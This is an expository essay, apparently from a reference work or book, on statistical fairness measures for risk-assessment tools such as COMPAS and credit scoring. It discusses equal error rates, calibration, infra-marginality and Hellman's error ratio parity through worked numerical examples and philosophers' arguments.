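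## The case for equal error rates and the case against it

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS resembles one that the Greens who would have repaid their loans could make about the bank. It rests on the principle that people who will not reoffend should face the same risk of being wrongly labeled likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

### Equal opportunity for people who would repay

Many political philosophers hold that equally qualified people should have equal chances of a job or a university place. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned a version of that idea into a fairness measure called equal opportunity. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires equal chances across groups for people who would default.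 If "will default" is the positive prediction, as "high risk" is for COMPAS, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

Equal opportunity avoids a well-known defect of statistical parity. A bank that knew exactly who would repay could satisfy equal opportunity by lending to all of those people and nobody else. This policy would violate statistical parity whenever the groups default at different rates. A bank could also satisfy statistical parity while choosing carefully among white applicants and carelessly among black ones, as long as it accepted the same share of each group.

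Hardt and colleagues tried their measures on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lenders often use a cut-off of 620, the score at which 18% of people fail to pay some debt for at least 90 days over the next 18 to 24 months. Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify under this single cut-off than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity would require different cut-offs by race, which would reduce the lender's profits.

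They also argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor predictions onto the decision maker. A lender that cares only about profit has little reason to study a small group if it cannot tell which members would repay, since it can refuse most of the group and lose little. Under equal opportunity, it must lend to the same share of the borrowers who would repay in each group. If it cannot identify them, it has to accept more defaults, and it can reduce these losses by collecting better information. This is a reason for a regulator to adopt the measure even if unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves.

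Two very different scores can produce the same error rates, so Hardt and colleagues do not treat a violation of their measure as proof of unfairness. Suppose one lender adds points to applicants' scores for belonging to a group that repays more often. Another lender scores people only by their wealth, which determines how likely they are to repay, but one group is richer. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases like these with identical distributions of scores, outcomes and group memberships. Anyone who objects only to the first lender must therefore be relying on something other than error rates.

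### Thresholds and infra-marginality

The formula that gave Sue the juror a threshold of about 0.91, under Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio, also applies to detention. Let C_FP be the cost of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and C_FN the cost of releasing someone who would. A judge should detain a defendant whose risk p is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), because above that threshold the expected cost of release, p × C_FN, is greater than the expected cost of detention, (1 − p) × C_FP. The lender in the credit study, unlike Blackstone, treated false negatives as the worse error. Lending to someone who defaulted cost it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, so it refused anyone whose risk of default was above 18%.

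A court can apply one threshold to everyone and still have unequal error rates. Suppose it considers detaining someone who would not reoffend as bad as releasing someone who would, and so detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. It knows the risk for each of 100 Greens and 100 Blues, and 36 people in each group would reoffend if released.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 40 with a 60% risk, of whom 24 would reoffend | 20 with a 60% risk, of whom 12 would reoffend |
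| Released | 60 with a 20% risk, of whom 12 would reoffend | 80 with a 30% risk, of whom 24 would reoffend |
| False positive rate | 16/64 = 25% | 8/64 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 12/36 = 33% | 24/36 = 67% |

Among people who would not reoffend, Greens are twice as likely as Blues to be in jail. Yet the two groups have equal base rates, and everyone in jail has the same 60% risk of reoffending. The groups differ only in how risk is spread among their members, as in Hedden's example of the two rooms.

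Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A court's standard shows in how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, but error rates also depend on people far from it. If the police arrested another 64 Greens who posed no risk, and the court released them all, the Greens' false positive rate would fall to 16/128, or 12.5%. It would then match the Blues' rate, although the court would still be detaining the same 40 Greens.

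The problem first arose with outcome tests, which look for discrimination by comparing how decisions turn out. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may have set a higher bar for them. But Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) point out in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that repayment rates include borrowers far above the bar, so the rates can differ even if the bank set the same bar for both groups. They analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the test can give misleading results in practice.

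Corbett-Davies and Goel later used this point to criticize error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), arguing that a gap in error rates reflects the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. Auditors have to infer a human judge's threshold from results, but as *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) observes, they can look at an algorithm's threshold directly, so they do not need error rates to detect a double standard.

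This is a strong objection to reading ProPublica's figures as proof of a double standard, but a weaker defence of the score, because the spread of risks partly depends on what the court knows. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* treats the risk scores in Broward County as reflecting underlying features of the population, but different questions would have produced different scores. The 80 Blues with a 30% risk might include some people at much higher risk and many at lower risk, whom the court cannot tell apart because it has poorer records on Blues. With better records, it might find that 40 Blues have a 60% risk and 60 have a 20% risk, just like the Greens. The gap in error rates would then disappear without any change to the threshold.

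The court could also close the gap by making its decisions about Greens less accurate. If it drew lots and detained only 20 of the 40 Greens with a 60% risk, both error rates would match the Blues'. It would make 32 mistakes about Greens instead of 28, and Greens with identical scores would be treated differently. Hardt and colleagues use this kind of randomisation to achieve equalized odds, and they acknowledge that it classifies everyone as poorly as the hardest group to classify. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object that such corrections can conflict with treating similar individuals alike, because a person's odds may jump at a cut-off.

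### Long's student

The philosopher Robert Long thinks unequal false positive rates are not unfair and should carry no weight in judging fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020), he imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and in each section, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are mistakes.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
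| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10, of which 2 are mistakes | 20, of which 4 are mistakes |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way. Long argues that members of a group cannot complain that an inequality is unfair to them if it gives them no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, and that if none of them can complain of unfairness, the inequality is not unfair. Filbert may still complain that his own grade is wrong, but Long holds that the risk he ran was the 20% chance that any given B is a mistake.

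That last step is doubtful. The 20% figure is the chance of a mistake for a student who has already received a B, not for one who has written an A paper and is waiting for the result. The 40% figure need not be Filbert's own risk either, since his paper may be an unusually good one. Long's reply is convincing because the teacher ignores which section a paper comes from, not because Bs are equally reliable in the two sections. In fact, his numbers imply that an A is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 but only 60% in Section 2.

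A teacher who ignores which section a paper comes from will get these numbers only if the A papers in Section 2 are harder to recognise. If the A papers in the two sections were alike, the teacher would tend to misgrade the same share of them in each section. The false positive rates would then be equal, and Bs would be less reliable in Section 1, where fewer papers deserve them.

Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates leads to absurd advice. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the false positive rates would mean denying payments to some black people while paying white people with the same risk. This is awkward for anyone who supports equal error rates as a way to help black defendants, though someone who cares about the equal treatment of similar people might accept it more readily. On ProPublica's figures, the programme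 would miss 48% of the white people who were going to be rearrested and 28% of the black people. A white person left without help could make much the same complaint as a black defendant wrongly labelled higher risk.

Long argues that the appeal to equal opportunity confuses risk with certainty. If 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip with only 120 places, a fair lottery would give each of them the same 20% chance of missing out. A judge cannot hold such a lottery among people who will not reoffend, because nobody knows who they are. Long thinks the only way to equalise their chances is to give the groups different thresholds, which increases the total harm from mistakes. He leaves out the option of learning more about the group that the tool predicts badly, which Hardt and colleagues hope their measure will encourage.

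### Equal weight for risks and costs

Long judges a procedure by whether its thresholds give proper weight to the interests of everyone it puts at risk. If mistakes do equal harm to members of each group, everyone should face the same threshold. Long therefore also requires calibration, because a miscalibrated score in effect gives the groups different thresholds. If mistakes harm members of one group more, that group should have a different threshold.

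Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities. Suppose a needless detention is twice as bad as a mistaken release for black defendants, while the two mistakes are equally bad for white defendants. The formula then gives a threshold of 67% for black defendants and 50% for white defendants. The higher threshold would probably reduce false positives among black defendants, but the adjustment would depend on the harm of detention, not on their base rate.

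These harms are hard to compare. Needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as harm them, and Long leaves open how to weigh that risk against the risk to the public. He also allows that false positive rates can affect how much harm a detention does. When a neighbourhood already has many harmless people in jail, each further detention may do more damage to families and local life, which would justify a higher threshold there.

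Biased arrest records can also produce unequal error rates. With such records, COMPAS could be calibrated for rearrest and still overstate black defendants' risk of committing crimes. Long would correct that overstatement instead of equalising the false positive rates. Mayson (2019), a legal scholar, similarly treats distorted records and real differences in offending as separate problems, and she finds practical and conceptual difficulties with equalising a tool's results when the differences are real.

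In *Just Machines*, Castro accepts that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, but he says the same of calibration. He thinks both measures track only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of rules. He imagines a school district that finds that graduates of certain colleges raise test scores most and calls back only applicants from those colleges. But minority teachers tend to work in underfunded schools, where scores are hard to raise, and the favoured colleges are not diverse. The district could apply its rule impartially to everyone and still treat minority applicants unfairly. Castro's objection also counts against Long's position if Long requires only equal thresholds, though Long agrees that calibration and a uniform threshold do not guarantee a fair procedure.

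### Grant on evidence that disadvantaged people lack

Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both rearrest and failure to repay loans. A poor person who would neither be rearrested nor default still lives among people who are more likely to do so, and may have little other evidence to show a court or a bank. The philosopher David Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a tool labels everyone in poor neighbourhoods high risk because most people there are. If 60 of every 100 low-risk Greens live in such places, compared with 20 of every 100 low-risk Blues, low-risk Greens will be wrongly labelled high risk at three times the rate of low-risk Blues, even though the tool doesn't use group membership.

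This challenges Long's claim that people in the group with more false positives have no reason to prefer the other group. A black defendant who imagines being white, with the same address and arrests, will expect the same score. But someone who imagines having grown up white may also imagine a different address and fewer arrests, and would then have a reason to prefer the other group. Long's argument works if changing someone's race means changing only that fact, but it is much weaker if, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, a person's social circumstances are part of what race is.

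Of the philosophers who resist Long's conclusion, Grant is the one who defends equal error rates as a requirement of fairness, but Grant defines error differently. A court makes a false positive error if it detains someone whose real risk at the time of the decision was below the proper threshold, whatever would have happened later. If the risks of 60%, 30% and 20% in the court example are everyone's real chances, the court makes no errors about either group, so infra-marginality is no longer an objection. Hedden's coin predictor passes for the same reason. If the 60% is only an average of people whose real risks are 90% or 20%, the court is wrong about the people at 20%, and Grant's measure compares how likely such people are to be detained in each group.

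No auditor can calculate these rates, because court records contain arrests rather than people's real chances of reoffending. Grant accepts that we cannot always know whether a procedure is fair. The revised measure still conflicts with calibration in most cases where base rates differ. It also does not support ProPublica's percentages, which use the ordinary definition and might differ between the races even if COMPAS satisfied Grant's definition.

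### Models that work less well for groups already wronged

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that unequal performance matters, but they don't require equality. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they propose that a model is just only if improving its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups would disproportionately worsen it for advantaged ones. They argue that cameras, censuses and medical research have long worked better for people who are better off, because their designers treated those people as the norm. Exam-monitoring software that fails more often on darker skin, partly because of how cameras handle light, continues that pattern.

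Lazar and Stone's principle gives sensible results in the court example. If Blues are the disadvantaged group and better records would let the court predict their behaviour as well as it predicts Greens', the court should get the records. Drawing lots among high-risk Greens would equalise the error rates but do nothing for Blues. If no one could predict any better for Blues, the gap would be what they call an innocent statistical artefact, and the injustice would be less serious. They count infra-marginality as such an artefact. The injustice is worse when a model performs badly because of past wrongs, or when a powerful organisation endorses the model.

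They do not think Hedden's coin example counts against their view, because the rooms have no history of oppression and nothing is at stake in the predictions. In their view, the example leaves out the facts that make a model's poor performance unjust. They must therefore accept that the statistics alone cannot show when unequal performance is unjust.

Lazar and Stone apply their principle to the prediction as well as to the decision that follows. A judge who cites a score to justify a detention would be arguing in a circle if engineers had already adjusted the score to produce the decisions they wanted. Such adjustments could also let engineers impose their own idea of a just society without democratic approval. Lazar and Stone therefore suggest that engineers test a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and let officials choose among those thresholds.

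The principle does not specify which kind of performance matters. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants, a gap of three percentage points. The gap in false positive rates is more than 20 points. Someone who thinks COMPAS performs much worse for black defendants has to explain why false positives matter more than total errors, and the harms of detention are the obvious reason to consider.

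### The comparison with hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen approaches the dispute through employment, where people have argued about discrimination for much longer. In his example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. 180 of the men are qualified, but only 20 of the women are, because earlier sexism kept women from gaining experience. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, whatever their sex.

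| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 of 320 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| Qualified applicants judged unqualified | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Applicants judged qualified who really are | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

The error rates are equal, but the verdict "qualified" is far less reliable for women. Researchers often test for hiring bias with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under male and female names and compare the responses. An audit of this committee would find no bias, since changing an applicant's sex would not change the verdict. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that the committee is unbiased, and would see no reason of fairness to make it stricter with women so that its verdicts were equally reliable. If miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, he argues, it is hard to see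 why it would be unfair in sentencing.

He considers several possible differences between the courts and the committee. Courts use software and the committee does not, but the same verdicts would hardly become unfair because a computer reached them. Punishment harms people while a job benefits them, yet one can also describe avoiding prison as a benefit. Courts belong to the state, but he thinks a government department that hires staff should meet the same standards of fairness as a private firm. He admits that there may be other differences he has not ruled out.

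He then uses Long's argument to criticize calibration. A man whom the committee rejects would also have been rejected if he were a woman with the same application, so he has no reason to wish he were a woman. By Long's reasoning, he has no complaint about the difference in reliability. Hedden could answer that an employer who takes the verdicts at face value will have too much confidence in the women and too little in the men. But the obvious remedy is to count an applicant's sex against her, which employment discrimination law exists to prevent.

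The example is a good reason to doubt that fairness always requires calibration, but it is not a defence of equal error rates. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) says that perhaps neither measure defines fairness. He thinks fairness might in principle favour adjusting risk scores to equalise error rates, but he does not claim that judges should do so, since preventing crime and keeping the courts legitimate also matter.

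An audit study would also find no bias in COMPAS, because changing only a defendant's race would leave the score unchanged. Audits can miss unequal error rates in hiring too. Suppose the committee recognised only 10 of the 20 qualified women, because the other 10 had gained their skills in informal work that is hard to document on a CV. It would overlook 50% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, but an audit that changed only the names would still find no bias. Audits also do not test for disparate impact. Even in the original example, the committee judges 39% of men and 13% of women qualified. The women's rate is about a third of the men's, so a rejected woman could ask a court to make the employer justify its requirements.

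## Hellman's proposal to compare ratios of errors

A tool can wrongly flag many harmless people in a group because it predicts that group badly, or because it errs toward flagging its members. Hellman's measure, error ratio parity, addresses the second cause. It compares groups by their false positive rate divided by their false negative rate. Hellman does not say that a fair tool must have equal ratios, but she considers a large difference a reason to suspect unfairness when one of the groups was mistreated in the past.

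### Two ways to state a standard

Airport screeners search travellers on slight suspicion, because a needless search does little harm and a missed terrorist could kill many people. Juries convict only when they are nearly certain. Hellman argues that one can state each practice as either of two rules. Rule A sets how confident the decision-maker must be before searching or convicting someone. Rule B sets an acceptable ratio between the two kinds of error. Blackstone's ratio, which accepts ten guilty people going free to spare one innocent person, is a Rule B, and proof beyond reasonable doubt is the corresponding Rule A.

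A court risks releasing someone dangerous or detaining someone peaceful whatever the defendant's race, so Hellman sees no reason for the balance to differ between races. She writes that we should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". Her imagined jury, which convicts black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones, applies two versions of Rule A, which is disparate treatment. If Rule B is only another description of the same practice, applying two versions of Rule B is disparate treatment too. COMPAS appears to do this, since its false positive rate is higher than its false negative rate for black defendants and lower for white ones.

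### Ratios of rates and ratios of counts

Blackstone was counting people, whereas error ratio parity compares rates. The two calculations give different answers.

| | False positive rate / false negative rate | Number of false positives / number of false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 59% / 9% = 6.5 | 20 / 6 = 3.3 |
| Blues | 8% / 58% = 0.14 | 5 / 22 = 0.23 |
| COMPAS, black defendants | 45% / 28% = 1.6 | 805 / 532 = 1.5 |
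| COMPAS, white defendants | 23% / 48% = 0.49 | 349 / 461 = 0.76 |

The COMPAS ratio is 3.3 times as high for black defendants as for white ones by the first calculation and twice as high by the second.

The right-hand column belongs to a measure called treatment equality, which requires the ratio of the counts to be the same in each group. It comes from Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, who call the ratio itself a cost ratio. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses the name "cost ratio parity" for much the same requirement. If p is the base rate, the two ratios are related as follows:

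FPR / FNR = (false positives / false negatives) × p / (1 − p).

For the Greens, this is 20/6 × 66/34, or 6.5. When two groups have different base rates, the last factor differs between them, so a tool that makes both kinds of error in each group cannot satisfy both measures.

Berk and colleagues give an example with 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole. The last column shows the men's results after an adjustment to the tool.

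| | Women | Men | Men, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on parole, predicted to fail | 300 | 600 | 800 |
| Failed on parole, predicted to succeed | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Succeeded, predicted to fail | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Succeeded, predicted to succeed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 40% / 40% = 1 | 40% / 40% = 1 | 40% / 20% = 2 |
| False positives / false negatives | 200 / 200 = 1 | 200 / 400 = 0.5 | 200 / 200 = 1 |

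Before the adjustment, men and women have the same error rates, so the tool has error ratio parity. But it makes two false negatives for every false positive among men, as though wrongly keeping a man in prison were twice as bad as wrongly releasing him. Berk and colleagues note that some people could consider this unfair, since the two errors carry equal weight for women. The adjustment makes the number of false negatives per false positive the same for men and women, but the tool no longer has error ratio parity.

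Hellman defines her measure using error rates but often writes about error counts. Her abstract and her discussion of Blackstone both refer to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The argument from Rule B fits the counts better, because someone who would free ten guilty people to save one innocent person is comparing numbers of people. But the rates are better for comparing groups with different base rates. In the parole example, the men's ratio of counts was lower only because more men failed on parole, which gave the tool more opportunities to miss someone.

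### Why one standard can produce two ratios

Hellman raises an objection to her own argument: we cannot tell from either ratio which standard a court applied, because both ratios also depend on whom the court judges. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court should release nearly all of them, and its errors would differ greatly from those of a court that saw only strong cases, even if both courts followed the same rule. She therefore says that a disparity suggests unfairness but does not constitute it.

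Her concession also undermines the claim that Rule A and Rule B describe the same practice. Suppose a court knows everyone's risk and detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

| Risk of reoffending | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 |

The court wrongly detains 20 of the 40 harmless Greens and wrongly releases 10 of the 60 Greens who would reoffend, so their ratio of rates is 3. For the Blues, the figures are 10 of 60 and 20 of 40, and the ratio is 0.33. The court could bring the Greens' ratio close to the Blues' by raising the Greens' threshold to 70%. The Greens' false positive rate would fall to 20%, their false negative rate would rise to 47%, and the ratio would be 0.43. But the court would then release the 30 Greens with a 60% risk and detain the 20 Blues with the same risk. If Rule B refers to the errors a court ends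 up making, applying the same Rule B to both groups can require a different Rule A for each.

Hellman can still consistently hold that different versions of Rule B are disparate treatment and that unequal error ratios are only disparate impact if Rule B describes a choice about borderline cases, which is the most charitable reading. If the court's threshold is 50%, detaining another 100 people with exactly that risk adds 50 false positives and prevents 50 false negatives, an exchange of one for one. At Blackstone's threshold of 10/11, convicting another 11 borderline defendants means convicting ten guilty people and one innocent person. The rate of exchange depends only on the threshold, so on this reading Rule A and Rule B are equivalent, and using different rates for different races is disparate treatment. The ratio in a confusion table covers everyone, not just borderline cases, so it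 is at most evidence of the rate of exchange. Hellman supports this reading when she says that the ten-to-one ratio applies to people about whom we have the same amount of evidence.

Both of Hellman's legal claims then hold, but the argument from Rule B supports error ratio parity less than it first seemed to. It explains why the COMPAS figures look like a double standard without giving any reason to think that they are one.

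### A reason to check and a reason to hesitate

Hellman says that when the ratios differ, officials should check the data more thoroughly than they otherwise would. She says they should also hesitate to rely even on accurate data, because the differences in it may result from earlier injustice.

For the first, she cites *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which young men challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state relied on figures showing that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because officers might arrest a reckless young man but see a reckless young woman safely home. Better data can be expensive, and Hellman thinks the disparity should count as a reason to spend the money.

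*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reports a check of this kind on ProPublica's data. In one scenario, enough white defendants reoffended without being caught to make their true rate of reoffending equal to the rate recorded for black defendants. Even then, the two groups' true error rates could not be equal at the cut-off used.

In ProPublica's data, if the reoffending rate for white defendants were 51% instead of 39%, about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would in fact have reoffended. If COMPAS had rated all 296 lower risk, the false positive rate for white defendants would be 349 out of 1,192, or 29%. If it had rated them all higher risk, the rate would be 53 out of 1,192, or 4%. Both figures are well below the 45% for black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, still above the 28% for black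 defendants, and the error ratio for white defendants would be no higher than the present 0.49. A check could therefore find that black defendants do not reoffend more often than white defendants, and the disparity that prompted the check would still remain.

This is a problem for Hellman's claim that the disparity results from the base rates. Hedden's two rooms of coins have error ratios of 3 and 1 although their base rates are equal. The men and women on parole had different base rates and the same error ratio. Still, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden acknowledges that Hellman treats a disparity only as potential evidence of unfairness, and he allows that it may be such evidence. How strong the evidence is depends partly on how many people in each group are clear cases and how many are borderline.

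The base rates alone would give officials most of the same reasons for caution. Anyone who knows that the police rearrested black defendants more often than white ones, and who knows some of the history of American policing, already has grounds to doubt the records and ask what caused the difference. The suspicion comes from the history, and Hellman herself distinguishes racial differences in crime from a difference in disease between two random groups like the Greens and the Blues, even though her tables for the two cases contain the same numbers.

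Hellman thinks the error ratio adds something because it shows the human consequences. A difference in base rates harms nobody until someone acts on it, and the errors show who is harmed when someone does. That is a good reason to look at errors, but a ratio is a poor measure of how much harm they do. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 40% of the harmless people in one group and misses 20% of the dangerous ones, while in another group the figures are 4% and 2%. Both ratios are 2, although both error rates are ten times as high in the first group.

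For the same reason, more accurate predictions may not bring the ratios closer together, although Hellman expects them to and considers greater accuracy the most promising remedy. If the clinic halved the number of errors of each kind in each group, the ratios would still be 6.5 and 0.14. A tool could also equalize the ratios by becoming less accurate. If COMPAS missed 91% of the black defendants who were rearrested, instead of 28%, its ratio for black defendants would match its ratio for white defendants. It would still wrongly flag the same 805 black defendants, so none of them would be better off.

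The ratio is more useful when an auditor cannot see the decision-maker's standard. For example, a parole board may never say how much risk it tolerates. If it makes more false positives than false negatives for one race and the reverse for another, an auditor should ask why.

### Equal care

One possible answer is that the board cares less about one race than about the other. In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on the economist Gary Becker, who analysed discrimination by employers as a kind of preference, and on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who saw resentment as a response to a lack of goodwill.

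In their account, how much a decision-maker cares about each group affects how bad each error seems, which determines the threshold. Suppose a judge thinks that needlessly detaining a Blue is as bad as mistakenly releasing someone dangerous, but cares only half as much about needlessly detaining a Green. By the threshold formula, the judge will detain Blues whose risk is above 50% and Greens whose risk is above 33%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a practical measure of care, and treat a difference in this ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

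Hellman also treats the ratio as evidence, but of different things, so different facts would answer the charge. A county that showed it used the same threshold for everyone would largely answer a complaint of unequal concern, but it would not have shown that its arrest records were accurate or free from the effects of past injustice.

However, thresholds are an imperfect guide to concern. A judge who cares equally about everyone may still set a higher threshold for black defendants if jail harms them more than it harms others. A county that uses the same threshold for everyone can still neglect one group, for instance by paying clerks to correct mistakes in white defendants' records but not in black defendants'. Babic and Johnson King could call this unequal concern too, but an auditor who looked only at the thresholds would miss it.

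### Crime victims and the Slacker Bump

A judge who cares about black people also has reason to care about those who are not defendants, including victims of crime and the children of people in jail. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that the main racial wrong of American criminal justice is that it helps to keep black people in a lower social position. He would therefore ask whether a tool does black people as a whole more harm than good. He sees the benefits mostly as prevented crimes, since he takes most crime to occur between people of the same race. The harms extend well beyond defendants. He cites research in which a parent's imprisonment was associated with a 49% increase in infant mortality among black families, with no such increase among white families.

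Huq rejects measures based on false positives and sets treatment equality aside. Like Northpointe, he objects that a judge cannot know at the time which defendants are false positives. He adds that the law tolerates a great many mistaken stops and detentions, and that equalising the rates could burden the minority needlessly. His most important reason is that jailing someone who would have reoffended can damage that person's family and neighbourhood just as much as jailing someone who would not have. Hellman's ratio does not count this harm, because it leaves out everyone whose behaviour was predicted correctly.

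The difference between the two approaches affects where the threshold should be. Suppose preventing a minor crime has a benefit of 100, detaining someone causes a harm of 40, and the harm to family and neighbours adds another 20 if the defendant is black and nothing if the defendant is white. These harms occur whether or not the defendant would have reoffended, so detention is worthwhile only if 100 × p is greater than the total harm, where p is the probability of reoffending. The threshold is then 60% for black defendants and 40% for white ones. Huq favours a higher threshold for black defendants for less serious crimes, though he recognises that it would face strict scrutiny.

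For serious crimes he would use one threshold, because the harm to families is tiny compared with the harm of a murder or a rape. The arithmetic supports this less than he suggests. If preventing the crime is worth 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the thresholds fall to 6% and 4%. The gap is only two points, but the threshold for black defendants is still 1.5 times the other, and because serious violence is rare, many defendants may have a risk between the two.

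Hellman replies that Huq has changed the question. She asks whether black people whom the tool scores get fair treatment compared with white people whom it scores, and she argues that benefits to other black people cannot make up for unfairness to them. Her example, the Slacker Bump, uses the numbers from the clinic but replaces Greens with women, Blues with men, and a positive test with an A on an exam. Of the 38 well-prepared men, 22 get a C, while 20 of the 34 badly prepared women get an A. Many jobs still go mainly to one sex, so the men with undeserved Cs become weaker competitors for the jobs that men usually do, which benefits less skilled men who never took the exam. Hellman expects everyone to agree that this benefit does not make the exam fair to men.

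Hellman is right that a person can still have a complaint when someone else benefits. A man whom a court jails needlessly gains nothing from his neighbour's safety. Her comparison can also reveal a wrong that Huq's test might miss. In the example of the county that corrects only white defendants' records, black people as a whole may still gain more than they lose if the detentions prevent enough crime in black neighbourhoods. If white people gained more, Huq would consider other policies to offset the effect, but he would not necessarily reject the tool. Yet black defendants jailed because of uncorrected mistakes would have an obvious grievance against the county.

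The exam is a poor parallel for the courts, though. The less skilled men gain from the errors, and they have no claim to jobs that better-prepared men would otherwise have won. Crime victims gain mainly from correct predictions, and protecting them is one purpose of detention. A closer parallel would be testing for a contagious disease, where errors put some healthy Greens in quarantine but the testing protects other Greens from infection. The healthy Greens could still object if the clinic used a better test for Blues. But the fact that the quarantine protected other Greens would surely matter to whether it was unjust to Greens.

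The Slacker Bump example also assumes part of what is in dispute. Hellman herself accepts that unequal error ratios do not prove that the exam is unfair to men, so the example shows at most that *if* the exam is unfair to them, a benefit to other men does not cure it. Huq asks whether the practice as a whole worsens the position of black people. He does not think that unequal errors are in themselves a wrong that needs to be made up for, and Hellman accepts that benefits to others have some moral relevance.

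Huq's assumption about who benefits from detention is a more direct problem for his test. Hellman cites a federal survey in which 51% of violent victimisations between 2012 and 2015 involved a victim and an offender of the same race. If close to half of the crimes prevented by jailing black defendants would have had victims of other races, while black families bore nearly all the burden, far fewer detentions would pass the test.

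## Why unintended disparities may be wrong

Huq and Hellman disagree about whose interests to compare, but neither accuses officials of intending to harm black defendants. A county usually adopts a tool like COMPAS to prevent crime, much as an employer adopts a written test to find good staff. Anyone who blames the county or the employer for the resulting racial disparities needs a reason that does not depend on proving a bad motive.

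### What a disparity can reveal

The most cautious reason is that a disparity is evidence of discrimination. People who discriminate on purpose rarely admit it, and others discriminate without realising it. In the Supreme Court's 2015 opinion on the Fair Housing Act, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that disparate-impact claims let plaintiffs fight disguised hostility and unconscious prejudice that are hard to prove as disparate treatment.

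A disparity can also draw attention to a requirement that serves no purpose. Alabama once required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. Together these rules excluded about 41% of American women and fewer than 1% of men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the state argued that the rules measured strength but offered no evidence that they did, and the Supreme Court pointed out that Alabama could test applicants' strength directly. The women who sued did not have to prove that Alabama intended to exclude them.

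Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that this rationale fits the law. In a separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), he considered whether one could defend disparate-impact liability as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. He objected that the law does not accept an employer's good faith as a defence. If a disparity mattered only as evidence of a bad motive, an employer could defeat the claim by proving that its motive was innocent.

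One answer is that a disparity can be evidence of an employer's motives, which courts are poor at reading directly. They are better at judging whether the employer needs a requirement. An employer who keeps a useless rule after learning that it excludes women, or turns down an alternative that works just as well, at least looks indifferent to them. The Harvard law professor Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, distinguishes two forms of the rule against indirect discrimination. The weaker form requires an employer to show that a practice best serves its ordinary goals. The stronger form also requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the disparity, so the employer may have to give up some efficiency. The evidential rationale supports only the weaker form, because once an employer has shown that a test best serves its goals,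 the disparity is little evidence of the employer's motives. This rationale alone therefore gives critics little basis for objecting to an accurate model.

### Equality of opportunity

In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that honours its warriors and has always recruited them from rich families. Reformers open the warrior class to anyone who can pass a test of strength. Almost all the new warriors still come from rich families, because everyone else is too poorly fed to be strong. The test accurately measures strength, which matters in battle, but Williams thought such an opportunity was empty for people who were going hungry.

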